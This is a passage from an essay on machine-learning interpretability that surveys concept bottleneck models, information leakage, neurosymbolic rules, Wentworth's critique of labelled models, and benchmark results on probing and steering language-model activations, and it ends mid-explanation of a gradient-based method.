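Someone can ask a model for "a lack answer" and get a short one without knowing why that works. A critic could therefore say that neologisms only give people more ways to control a model, without helping them understand it. Different tests support different claims, and this criticism fairly describes some of the results.

| Test | What success is evidence for |
|---|---|
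| The new word changes answers to new questions | People can control the model with it |
| The word works with "not" and with other new words | The model treats it somewhat like an ordinary word |
| The model's definition has the same effect as the word | The definition tells that model what to do |
| The definition also works on another model | The two models respond to it in similar ways |
| Swapping an internal state changes several kinds of answer as expected | The state stands for the same thing in different uses |
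| People who have read only the definition can identify new examples | People and the model share at least part of the meaning |

Plug-in evaluation goes further than simple control because it tests the definition, but it still takes place entirely within the model. Hewitt and colleagues scored the answers by counting words or sentences, or by asking Gemini-2.5-Pro to rate them, so the results for flattery depend on what a model rates as flattery. The blog post also says that nobody has worked out when models can describe what they have learned. It suggests that they may be worse at it when a concept is less closely tied to particular words, which would include many fuzzy concepts.

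To test directly whether a model and people share a word's meaning, a researcher could train the word on descriptions of tasteful rooms, ask the model to define it, and give the definition to people who had never seen the examples. Those people and the model would then sort new rooms, including cheap tasteful rooms and expensive tasteless ones. If they agreed only when taste and price went together, the word might mean "expensive".

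When a person and a model both have a concept but apply it differently, the person can understand the model's version without agreeing with it. A grandmaster might understand exactly why AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and still think that a human player should capture on h5. A better test of understanding than agreement is whether the grandmaster can predict, in new positions, when AlphaZero's choice will differ from their own.

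## Systems designed to hold their concepts explicitly

Researchers apply probes, sparse autoencoders and new words to a finished model, so they have to work with whatever concepts it has learned. Another approach is to choose the concepts first and build a network that can reach its answer only through them. Designers can guarantee that such a network has a state for each concept and that its answer depends on those states, but it is much harder to guarantee that each state represents the concept it is labeled with.

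### Scores first, then an answer

A concept bottleneck model first turns an input, such as a photograph or a story, into a list of scores, one for each concept that a person has named in advance. It then computes its answer from those scores alone. Each concept has its own neuron. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) compares this arrangement to the localist representations of early neural network research.

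Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. In the most flexible version, the network learns both stages together by minimizing

total loss = answer loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

Each loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. If λ is close to zero, the network can use the concept scores for anything that helps it get the answer right.

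Suppose a model uses two stages to classify stories by whether they describe cruelty. The first stage gives each story scores between 0 and 1 for harm, intent and justification. The second calculates harm + intent − 2 × justification and outputs "cruel" if the total is above 1.

| Story | Harm | Intent | Justification | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy pulls the wings off a fly | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | Cruel |
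| Joke at a shy colleague's expense | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Not cruel |
| Vet sets a dog's leg | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 | Cruel |
| The same story after a correction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.3 | Not cruel |

The model's justification score of 0.2 doesn't reflect the vet's reason for hurting the dog. A person who notices this can change the score to 1, and the second stage then gives the right answer without retraining. The correction applies only to this story, so the model may make the same mistake in another story about a vet. Someone who agrees with all three scores for the joke but still finds it cruel has no score to correct, because the disagreement is about the formula or a concept missing from the list.

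### X-rays and birds

The idea is old, but early versions were less accurate than ordinary networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it and tested it on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The second was identifying 200 bird species in about 12,000 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

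They trained the two stages in three ways. In the independent version, the second stage learned from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, it learned from the scores of an already trained first stage. In the joint version, the stages learned together. The table compares these with a standard network and with one that predicted the concepts as a side task but didn't have to use them for its answer.

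| Network | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, learning the concepts improved accuracy slightly, but making the model predict from the concepts alone lowered accuracy. The concept scores were fairly accurate, with the bottleneck models getting about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the standard network.

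To simulate an expert who corrects the model, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped considerably with the birds, although a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake, as the researchers acknowledge for the birds. The researchers had also given every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote.

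In another test, the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. They don't expect every set of concepts to give this advantage, because it depends on which concepts the designer picks and on what changes between training and testing.

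More worryingly, when the concepts had very little weight in joint training on the knee data, replacing the predicted concept scores with the true labels slightly increased the error. The second stage must therefore have been using the scores for something other than the concepts they were supposed to represent.

### What a wing-colour score can carry

Suppose the first stage of a model gives crows a score of about 0.97 for "black wings" and ravens about 0.91. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the second stage can learn to classify birds above 0.94 as crows and birds below it as ravens. The scores may differ because the first stage scores birds with heavier bills slightly lower, in which case the "black wings" score also contains information about bills. If someone corrects a raven's score to 1 because its wings are certainly black, the model will classify it as a crow.

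Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a task in which the concepts should have been useless. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct label was "no" for every image. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

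The first network had learned nothing about odd and even numbers, so joint training cannot explain the result. Its scores depended on how far each image was from the boundary of the concept. For example, a 9 might look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher score for the concept "4", although both scores are close to zero. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions that preserves some of the data's structure.

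Joint training can make leakage much worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were true. The bottleneck had scores for only two. They measured success by how often the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. Two true labels would allow a score of 0.875:

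1. If both known concepts are true, the answer is "yes", and if neither is true, it is "no".
2. If only one is true, which happens in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, the answer depends on the third concept.
3. In a quarter of all pairs, therefore, both cases look the same and count as ties.
4. The best possible score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

The jointly trained model scored 0.999. Its scores for the other two concepts also encoded information about the third. Adding a third score without a label did not reliably help, because that score often encoded a mixture of concepts.

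Leakage is especially awkward for fuzzy concepts because a decimal score that can express a degree, such as 0.4 for mild harm, can also carry unrelated information. A middling score for a joke's harm could reflect how harmful the joke was, or its length, its setting or anything else that helped during training.

### Forcing a choice

An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. The crow and the raven would then have the same value for "black wings", so the second stage could no longer use that score to tell them apart.

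A discrete codebook applies a similar restriction to whole activation vectors. The network has a fixed list of vectors, called codes, and replaces each activation vector with the nearest code or the sum of a few codes. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues proposed a version for language models called "codebook features". Each code is either in use or not, so researchers can list the passages that use it without choosing a threshold.

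Forcing a network to choose one code from a small set also discards differences of degree. Suppose it can represent how cruel a story is with only three codes, for 0, 0.5 and 1. Stories at 0.74 and 0.76 get different codes despite being almost equally cruel, while stories at 0.76 and 1 get the same code. Eleven evenly spaced codes would reduce the largest rounding error from 0.25 to 0.05, but neighbouring codes would then differ so little that it would be hard to give each a distinct meaning.

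A network that can add codes can also use their sums to recover the degrees. With codes worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, each either used or not, it can represent eight levels from 0 to 0.875. The degree is then explicit only to a reader who knows how to combine the codes, and someone who labels each code separately might miss it.

Rounding doesn't fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts with no everyday meaning could capture a surprising amount of information about the digit images. Ten such concepts can produce up to 1,024 patterns, so a whole pattern may identify something that no single concept describes. They recommend keeping the graded scores at least as a diagnostic. If the graded scores predict the answer much better than the rounded ones, the list of concepts probably needs revising.

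### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The larger problem with strict bottlenecks is that people can rarely list every relevant concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is therefore necessary. He distinguishes two forms. A score can carry extra information about another concept, or it can carry extra information about the answer:

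I(score; answer) > I(true concept label; answer)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. He calls leakage benign if it adds information that the named concepts leave out and keeps each concept's own information in a part of the network that a correction changes.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that requires the network to predict the answer with all the named concepts set to their true values. This rewards it for relying on those concepts and using its other information only to fill the gaps. On a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a strict bottleneck. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the bottleneck's, and it responded well to corrections. Some leaky models he trained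 without the extra term hardly responded at all.

He also checked whether the leaky model used the named concepts in the same way as the strict one. For each species, he compared the five numbers with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two strict models that started from different random numbers. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

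This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections are compatible, but weaker evidence that people can understand the model, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that explanations from a strict model with a missing concept are partial too. He doesn't address the worry that leaked information may include accidental patterns that fail on new data.

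His argument applies especially to cruelty, since nobody has a complete list of what makes an act cruel. A strict bottleneck built from harm, intent and justification would misjudge cases that depend on something else, such as humiliation. A leaky bottleneck might judge those cases correctly, but its three scores would not explain its judgments.

### Concept embeddings and fuzzy rules

Concept embeddings also allow leakage. For each concept, the network computes a vector from the input as well as a score, and the second stage can use both. The vector for "yellow" could record the shade, where the colour appears, or something unrelated to colour. These models are often more accurate than those with single scores, for much the same reason that leaky models are. People can still correct a concept by swapping its vector for another that the network has computed for that input, but the swap may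 not remove the extra information. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) points out that the individual numbers in a vector for "yellow" have no clear meaning.

The Deep Concept Reasoner uses concept vectors only to write a rule, which it then applies to the concepts' scores. The scores are truth degrees between 0 and 1, as in Zadeh's fuzzy logic. For each concept, one small network determines whether the rule includes it, and another determines whether it counts for or against the answer. For a banana, the rule might be "yellow and not round", with softness left out because bananas can be hard or soft.

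For a fruit that is soft to degree 0.9, round to degree 0.2 and yellow to degree 0.7, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The rule leaves out softness, so that concept gets the value 1, which has no effect on an "and".
2. "Not round" has degree 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
3. "Yellow" has degree 0.7.
4. "And" takes the smallest value, so the fruit is a banana to degree 0.7.

The result depends on the choice of logic. In another standard fuzzy logic, "and" multiplies the values, so the degree would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Making the fruit slightly rounder lowers the product, but it leaves the minimum unchanged as long as yellowness is still the smaller value.

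Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of tables, images and graphs, but not on ordinary text. They report improvements of up to 25% over other interpretable models and say the method rediscovered known rules.

The design keeps the final calculation readable, but the rule still depends on unreadable vectors and can differ between inputs. Two fruits with identical scores for softness, roundness and yellowness might get different rules and therefore different answers. A person could read both rules without learning why the model applied a different one to each fruit. Leakage could then affect the choice of rule instead of the scores.

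### Bottlenecks inside language models

The same problem is harder for language models, since no short list of concepts is enough to predict the next word. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, started with the easier task of classifying texts. They asked ChatGPT for concepts that would suggest each possible answer, such as "overpriced" for a negative restaurant review, and used a separate model to score how closely each text matched each concept. They then trained a bottleneck on those scores. The resulting model classified 98.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

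Much of that accuracy came from a step that changed what the scores mean. Before training, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different answer from the text's label. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, but it also gives a positive review that complains about prices a zero for "overpriced". The network therefore learns to score something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", so the concept's score partly depends on the answer. Human raters gave the match between concepts and their high-scoring texts an average of 4.1 out of 5. That test would probably not reveal the problem, because the texts with the highest scores for "overpriced" would be negative reviews that do complain about prices.

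Sun and colleagues also removed "overpriced" from the trained model, which changed its classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A second language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about high prices. For the other 21%, the second model may have been wrong, or the "overpriced" score may have reflected something other than high prices.

To generate text, the researchers added a side layer of unlabelled numbers to Llama3-8B, next to the concept scores. Because the model could rely on the side layer and ignore the concepts, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the side layer, while training the side layer to prevent that detection. Raising the score for a news topic such as "sport" then made the model write about that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without this training. However, the classifier is linear, so a concept could remain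 in the side layer in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can detect. The news model also had only four concepts, so the side layer had to supply nearly everything else needed to write an article.

The company Guide Labs has tried a far longer list of concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the company's model Steerling-8B, which was trained with a bottleneck from the start. They extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a labelling system that annotated over a trillion tokens. The model's concept module sits between its last layer and the table that scores possible output tokens. Each token's score is the sum of contributions from the concepts and from parts without a label, so anyone can split it exactly. For example, a score of 3.0 for "cruel"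 might consist of 1.4 from a concept for animal suffering, 0.6 from one for childhood and 1.0 from the unlabelled parts.

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power, with and without the concept module, and report that the penalty for including it stayed small and fixed. Larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. If independent tests confirm these results, they will count against the common assumption that the penalty for interpretability increases as models grow.

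An online post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The additive design partly answers this, since each concept's contribution is part of the token's score. But an exact sum can't establish that the state labelled "animal suffering" tracks only animal suffering, which is the problem of leakage again. A list built from tags also favours concepts that people already have words for, so a concept without a name would probably end up in the unlabelled part.

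Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, name the concepts after training instead of fixing a list of concepts in advance. They attach small modules to several layers of a model and make it predict its answer from the modules' outputs. They then name each output with help from a language model, based on the phrases and examples associated with that output. To check whether the model uses these outputs, they remove the ones that most support an answer and compare the effect with removing the same number at random.

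The method performed about as well as an ordinary model at detecting toxic comments. It was less accurate at recognizing emotions in short texts, especially rare emotions, although starting from a model already trained on the task greatly reduced the gap. Ranjbar and colleagues caution that some outputs may have no clear human name. Their design guarantees that the states affect the answer, but researchers still have to work out what the states mean, as they do with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

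### Graphs with vectors for nodes

All these designs give the model a flat list of concepts, which doesn't solve the binding problem. Eric Drexler has proposed a format, called quasilinguistic neural representations, that also makes the relations between concepts explicit. It represents knowledge as a graph in which each node is a vector and each link is a separate item that a program can list. Tensor products, by comparison, encode the relations within the activation vector itself.

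The story of the boy and the fly might have nodes for the boy, the fly, the act and the motive, with links showing who did what to whom and why. An inspector could follow the links without decoding any vectors. The vector for the motive could record details that a word like "fun" leaves out, such as how much the boy enjoyed himself and whether he understood that the fly might suffer. Drexler compares the vectors to points in a space of faces, where small differences are easy to represent but hard to put into words. He thinks models of human values in this format could preserve ambiguities, disagreements and inconsistencies, which a fixed list of yes-or-no concepts would remove.

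The first of his two main claims about safety is that such graphs should tend to be interpretable, because separate nodes and links encourage separate meanings. People could translate some graphs into ordinary language, with some loss of detail, and explain others with diagrams or demonstrations. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell, for example, that a graph was about humans rather than trees, but much of its content would remain opaque.

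The second claim is that if a system keeps its knowledge in a store outside the network, people could correct an entry roughly as they would edit a list of statements. Several systems could share the same store, so one edit could correct them all without retraining.

Drexler's 2022 account is a proposal and reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether trained systems would use the format as he hopes. The research on bottlenecks gives some reason for doubt. The format allows the vector for the boy to also record that he was cruel, and deleting the link between him and the act would then leave the accusation in place. Drexler notes that a pair of vectors can encode a relationship without any explicit link. He also expects networks to absorb frequently used knowledge from the store into their own weights, and a later edit to the store would not change those copies.

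## The argument that explicit representation makes a system more reliable

Much of the interest in concept bottlenecks and editable stores of knowledge comes from the hope that explicit concepts will make AI systems more reliable. A reliable system behaves as intended across its inputs, including unfamiliar ones, which is different from being easy to check or correct. A pocket calculator is reliable, although few of its users could check its circuits. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula is easy to check and correct, but it gives wrong answers until someone fixes the formula.

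For a fuzzy concept, it is not always clear what counts as behaving as intended. If people disagree about whether a message is harassment, a filter cannot satisfy all of them. It can still get the clear cases right, treat similar messages alike and pass doubtful ones to a person.

### The argument in four steps

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. People can inspect content that a system represents explicitly.
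2. Inspection shows whether this content matches the concept they intended.
3. The system's behaviour depends on the content.
4. People can correct any mismatch they find.

If all four claims are true, explicit representation should help people make the system more reliable. But the improvement also depends on the people, who have to inspect the system and correct it well. Suppose a filter makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer fixes 60 of those errors but also overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, that adds 198 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 238.

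### The neurosymbolic case

The best case for explicit representation comes from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with systems that reason using explicit symbols and rules. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that neural networks can produce outputs that violate known constraints, and that they struggle when new inputs differ from their training data. A separate symbolic component can address the first problem. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, a language model suggests steps in a search for mathematical proofs, and a program called Lean checks the proofs and can reject bad steps.

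d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, proposes a cycle in which researchers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them formally, and train the results back into a more compact network. One of his examples is a network that learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. Researchers might extract the rule that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. The rule applies to any number of towers of any height, including towers much taller than those in the training pictures. The same rule, with "larger" for "taller", applies to handwritten digits.

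The rule extends to new cases whether or not anyone reads it, so this argument is separate from the one about inspection. Explicit rules can also prevent errors from building up over many steps. If a network gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A program that applies a correct rule exactly does not lose accuracy this way.

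An explicit rule can still be wrong. Researchers measure an extracted rule's fidelity, or how closely it matches the network's behaviour. If the network treats friendly insults as harassment, a rule with perfect fidelity will too. D'Avila Garcez acknowledges that extraction describes the network, not the world. He also calls extraction the main bottleneck for his approach, and daunting, if not impossible, for large language models. He therefore suggests extracting rules from small parts of a network during training.

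Exact reasoning is also less useful when the concept is fuzzy. Unlike "taller than", the relation "about as harsh as" can fail over a long chain of comparisons. In a series of 100 messages, each might be barely harsher than the one before, even though the first is a joke and the hundredth is a threat. A program that accepts the joke and follows the rule "a message about as harsh as an acceptable one is acceptable" will approve the threat without making a logical error. This is the sorites paradox again, and the small inaccuracy in the rule builds up over the steps, much as a network's errors do.

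Belle and Marcus do not claim that explicit rules are enough. They note that a network may still break a rule that it was penalized for breaking during training, and that it may learn something other than what its designers intended. Their evidence that language models reason poorly comes from studies published in 2025 or earlier, so it may not apply to the strongest current models. The case for checking outputs against explicit constraints does not depend on that evidence, since even a rare error can be serious.

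### Renaming the sprinkler

The alignment researcher John Wentworth challenges the claim that inspection reveals meaning. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, he considers a standard causal model of a wet sidewalk. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use. Either can make the sidewalk wet, and therefore slippery.

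The model looks easy to interpret only because of its labels. If a programmer replaces "rain", "sprinkler" and the other names with random strings, the program performs the same calculations. The same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's productivity. Wentworth's argument extends Drew McDermott's renaming test from stored statements to models of cause and probability.

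Without labels, a reader of the diagram could not tell rain from the sprinkler by the arrows alone, because each has one arrow from the season and one to the wet sidewalk. The probabilities might help, since it may rain more in spring while people use sprinklers more in summer. The reader could also watch when each variable changes and compare those changes with the weather. Researchers use a similar method to try to find out what a direction in a neural network represents.

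Wentworth concludes that interpretability is mainly the problem of connecting a system's internal states to things in the world, and that logic and probability do not solve it. He suggests that labels can even be harmful, because people who see a variable labelled "sprinkler" think they know what it means, whereas with an unlabelled network it is obvious that they don't know.

One good reply in the comments on the post is that the number of unlabelled parts matters. If a probabilistic model needs five unlabelled numbers for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is clearly easier to interpret. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people could understand neither. The commenter therefore prefers the weaker claim that logical and probabilistic systems can also be "giant inscrutable messes".

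Another reply is that designers can build and test parts separately. If a team builds a part to detect rain and tests it on rain before connecting it to the rest of the system, the part's label will probably be more accurate than one that someone attaches to a part of a network trained only on the final task. A third reply is that a known structure is informative even without labels. People who know that a system performs probabilistic inference on a network of causes already understand an important part of what it does.

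These replies show that some designs are easier to interpret than others, but they do not refute Wentworth's main point. A concept bottleneck trained on labelled examples of friendship probably has a score that tracks friendship to some extent. The label is a reasonable first guess at what the score measures, but people still have to test it, especially on unusual friendships.

The replies also become weaker for large systems, because nobody can define a billion variables as carefully as a few people can define five. It is unclear whether a learning system could produce a model of everything a language model knows that people could read. Some commenters point to large programs that people can understand, such as the Unity game engine, but people designed and wrote those programs.

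### A friendly insult in three filters

Suppose a messaging service wants to block harassment. One old friend writes to another, "You idiot, see you at eight." The service should allow this message, but it should block the same words from a stranger who has found out where the recipient lives. It should also block a polite message from a stalker who describes the recipient's route home, and insults from a friend whom the recipient has asked to stop.

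Three filters represent harassment explicitly in different ways, and each has access to the earlier conversation:

- The first follows a written rule, "Block any message that insults the recipient."
- The second reads a learned direction in a language model's activations and blocks messages that score above 0.6.
- The third computes named scores for insult, threat and friendship. It blocks a message if insult + threat − friendship is above 0.5.

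| Message | Intended result | Written rule | Learned direction | Named scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult between old friends | Allow | Block | 0.70, block | 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.7, block |
| Same words from the stranger | Block | Block | 0.90, block | 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.0 = 1.5, block |
| Polite message from the stalker | Block | Allow | 0.65, block | 0.0 + 0.8 − 0.0 = 0.8, block |
| Insult from a friend asked to stop | Block | Block | 0.80, block | 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.2, allow |

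All three filters wrongly block the friendly insult. The written rule makes the reason obvious, so someone can add "unless the sender and recipient are friends". That exception fixes this case but also allows the insult from the friend who was asked to stop.

With the learned direction, the reading of 0.70 does not explain the mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would allow the friendly insult but also the stalker's message, and no threshold gets both right. The service could collect examples of friendly insults, train a new direction, and check whether it works on new conversations. Retraining would not help if the filter received only the message, because the friend's words and the stranger's are identical and would produce identical activation vectors.

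A reviewer can see from the named scores that the likely cause is the friendship score, since 0.3 is too low for old friends. If the reviewer raises it to 0.8, the total falls to 0.2 and the filter allows the message. But the friendly insult now has the same three scores as the insult from the friend who was asked to stop. No formula that uses only these scores can separate the two messages, even if every score is accurate. The service needs another concept, such as whether the recipient has objected.

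The written rule is therefore the easiest to inspect and the learned direction the hardest, but neither is reliable here. A reviewer can use the named scores to find one error and to see that the list of concepts is incomplete. This is a benefit of explicit concepts, although someone has to notice the problem and add the missing concept.

### Replacing a fuzzy concept with written criteria

Suppose the service tries to write down exactly what counts as harassment. Its first problem is that "friends" is fuzzy too. It could define friends as people who have exchanged at least 50 messages. A program can apply this definition without judgment, but an abusive former partner would count as a friend and a new housemate might not. More exceptions could fix these cases, but each would need its own boundary.

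Alternatively, the service could keep the rule vague and block messages "intended to hurt". This is closer to what people mean by harassment, but a person or a model then has to decide which messages qualify. The rule is explicit, but much of the skill needed to apply it remains tacit, as one would expect from Dennett's regress argument.

Sometimes a sharp rule is better even though it fits the concept less well. Many countries use a minimum voting age instead of testing each person's maturity. Some mature 17-year-olds can't vote, but everyone knows where the line is, and officials can't apply it differently to people they dislike. A sharp rule against harassment could have similar advantages, because someone whose message was blocked could see which rule applied and appeal if the service misapplied it.

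People may start to treat the rule as the concept itself. A filter that follows its written rule perfectly would then look reliable, even if it let the polite stalker's messages through. Belle and Marcus similarly concede that formal approaches may miss harms that people cannot quantify. Known rules are also easier to evade, for example by misspelling an insult. People should therefore test a rule for a fuzzy concept against cases they have judged without it.

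### When a readable state is a poor control

The argument for reliability also assumes that behaviour depends on the explicit content. Tacit tendencies, such as the chess program's tendency to bring out its queen early, are one exception, and leakage into a score labelled "friendship" would be another. Even when a direction tracks a concept accurately, changing the activation vector along it may not change behaviour as intended.

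For example, suppose a model has two relevant numbers. The first is the level of harassment plus the level of swearing, and the second is the level of swearing alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the exact level of harassment, so a good probe would use the direction (1, −1).

If a message has harassment 1 and swearing 2, its vector is (3, 2). Adding the probe's direction gives (4, 1), which represents harassment 3 and swearing 1. To raise harassment by 1 without changing swearing, a researcher should add (1, 0) instead. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore differ from the best direction for changing it.

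*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The detection test also included difficult negative examples, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

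Their detection score measures how well a method ranks positive examples above negative ones, and guessing would score 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the presence of the concept, fluency and how well the model followed the user's instruction. It uses the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in otherwise useless text.

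| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent with its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE latents with the training examples greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. These results are strong evidence that people should test detection and steering separately. The direction trained for both tasks steered much better than the probe did, so one direction can serve both purposes if researchers train it for both.

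Prompting was far better than SAE latents for steering, so anyone who wants a model to write about a topic will usually do better to ask for it. But this comparison does not settle whether explicit representation makes a system more reliable, because an overseer may want to detect or control something precisely when the model does not follow instructions.

The word-count method uses no information from inside a language model, but its detection score was almost as high as the probe's. Many of the concepts in the test must therefore have been easy to recognize from vocabulary. Harassment is harder to recognize this way, since a friend and a stranger can use exactly the same words.

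### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAE results on the automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users add tags such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active in most posts with a given tag but in few without it, and after further filtering kept the 50 best matches for each site.

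With these latents, steering at several of the sites performed about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but worse than prompting. Removing the filter that selected latents that seemed likely to affect the model's output reduced performance only modestly. So for these latents, a good match with a human label was a fairly good sign that the latent could also affect behaviour.

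This is the best evidence here that a correctly labeled latent can also be a useful control. But the researchers chose the best 50 matches from SAEs with about 131,000 latents, so the result shows only that some latents are good controls. An overseer needs a good control for a specific concept, such as harassment for the service in the example. Retraining the SAE could also change which latents are available.

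Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, and recommend it more for research than for everyday use. They think steering can test a label, because a latent that reliably makes a model write about baseball probably has something to do with baseball. A correction to a deployed system must meet a higher standard, because it has to fix the unwanted behaviour without harming the system's other behaviour.

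### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

If SAE latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built from them might be more reliable than an ordinary probe when data are scarce or inputs are unfamiliar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, including recognizing front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

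The researchers picked a method for each task using separate validation data, so that they wouldn't just choose whichever one happened to do best on the test. They did this once with only ordinary methods available and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up using an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when training data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

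The most relevant test for reliability used eight tasks whose new inputs differed from the training data, for example by being in another language. SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. For three tasks, the researchers then tried to improve the SAE probes by inspecting their latents. They took the eight latents that best separated the training examples, used a language model to describe each one, and had another model rank the descriptions by relevance.

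One task was to recognize the phrase "living room". Of the eight latents, the highest-ranked responded to mentions of living rooms, and the lowest-ranked to objects and materials related to scientific experiments. For this task and one other, a probe that used only the top latent did better on the unfamiliar inputs than one that used all eight, by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The researchers concluded that the third task needed all eight latents.

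This small example directly supports the argument, because readable descriptions helped identify latents that were relevant only by accident, and removing those latents improved performance. But the model that ranked the descriptions had been told how the inputs would change, which an overseer often won't know in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods could reveal many of the same things, including accidental patterns and faulty data, so readable parts can help without being the best way to get these benefits.

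### Directions from labelled examples

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, a preprint of work that later appeared in *Science*, used labelled examples to find directions for chosen concepts. Their method can work with as few as 64 examples per concept:

1. Run labelled texts through a language model and record the activation vectors at each layer.
2. Train a nonlinear predictor for each layer to recognize the concept.
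3. Find the directions in which small changes to the vector most affect the prediction.
4. Measure new texts along these directions and combine the readings from all layers into one prediction.

The third stage uses the predictor's gradient, which is a list of how quickly the prediction changes as each number in the vector changes. If ∇f is the gradient for one example, the method averages the grid ∇f ∇fᵀ over all n examples:

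M = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

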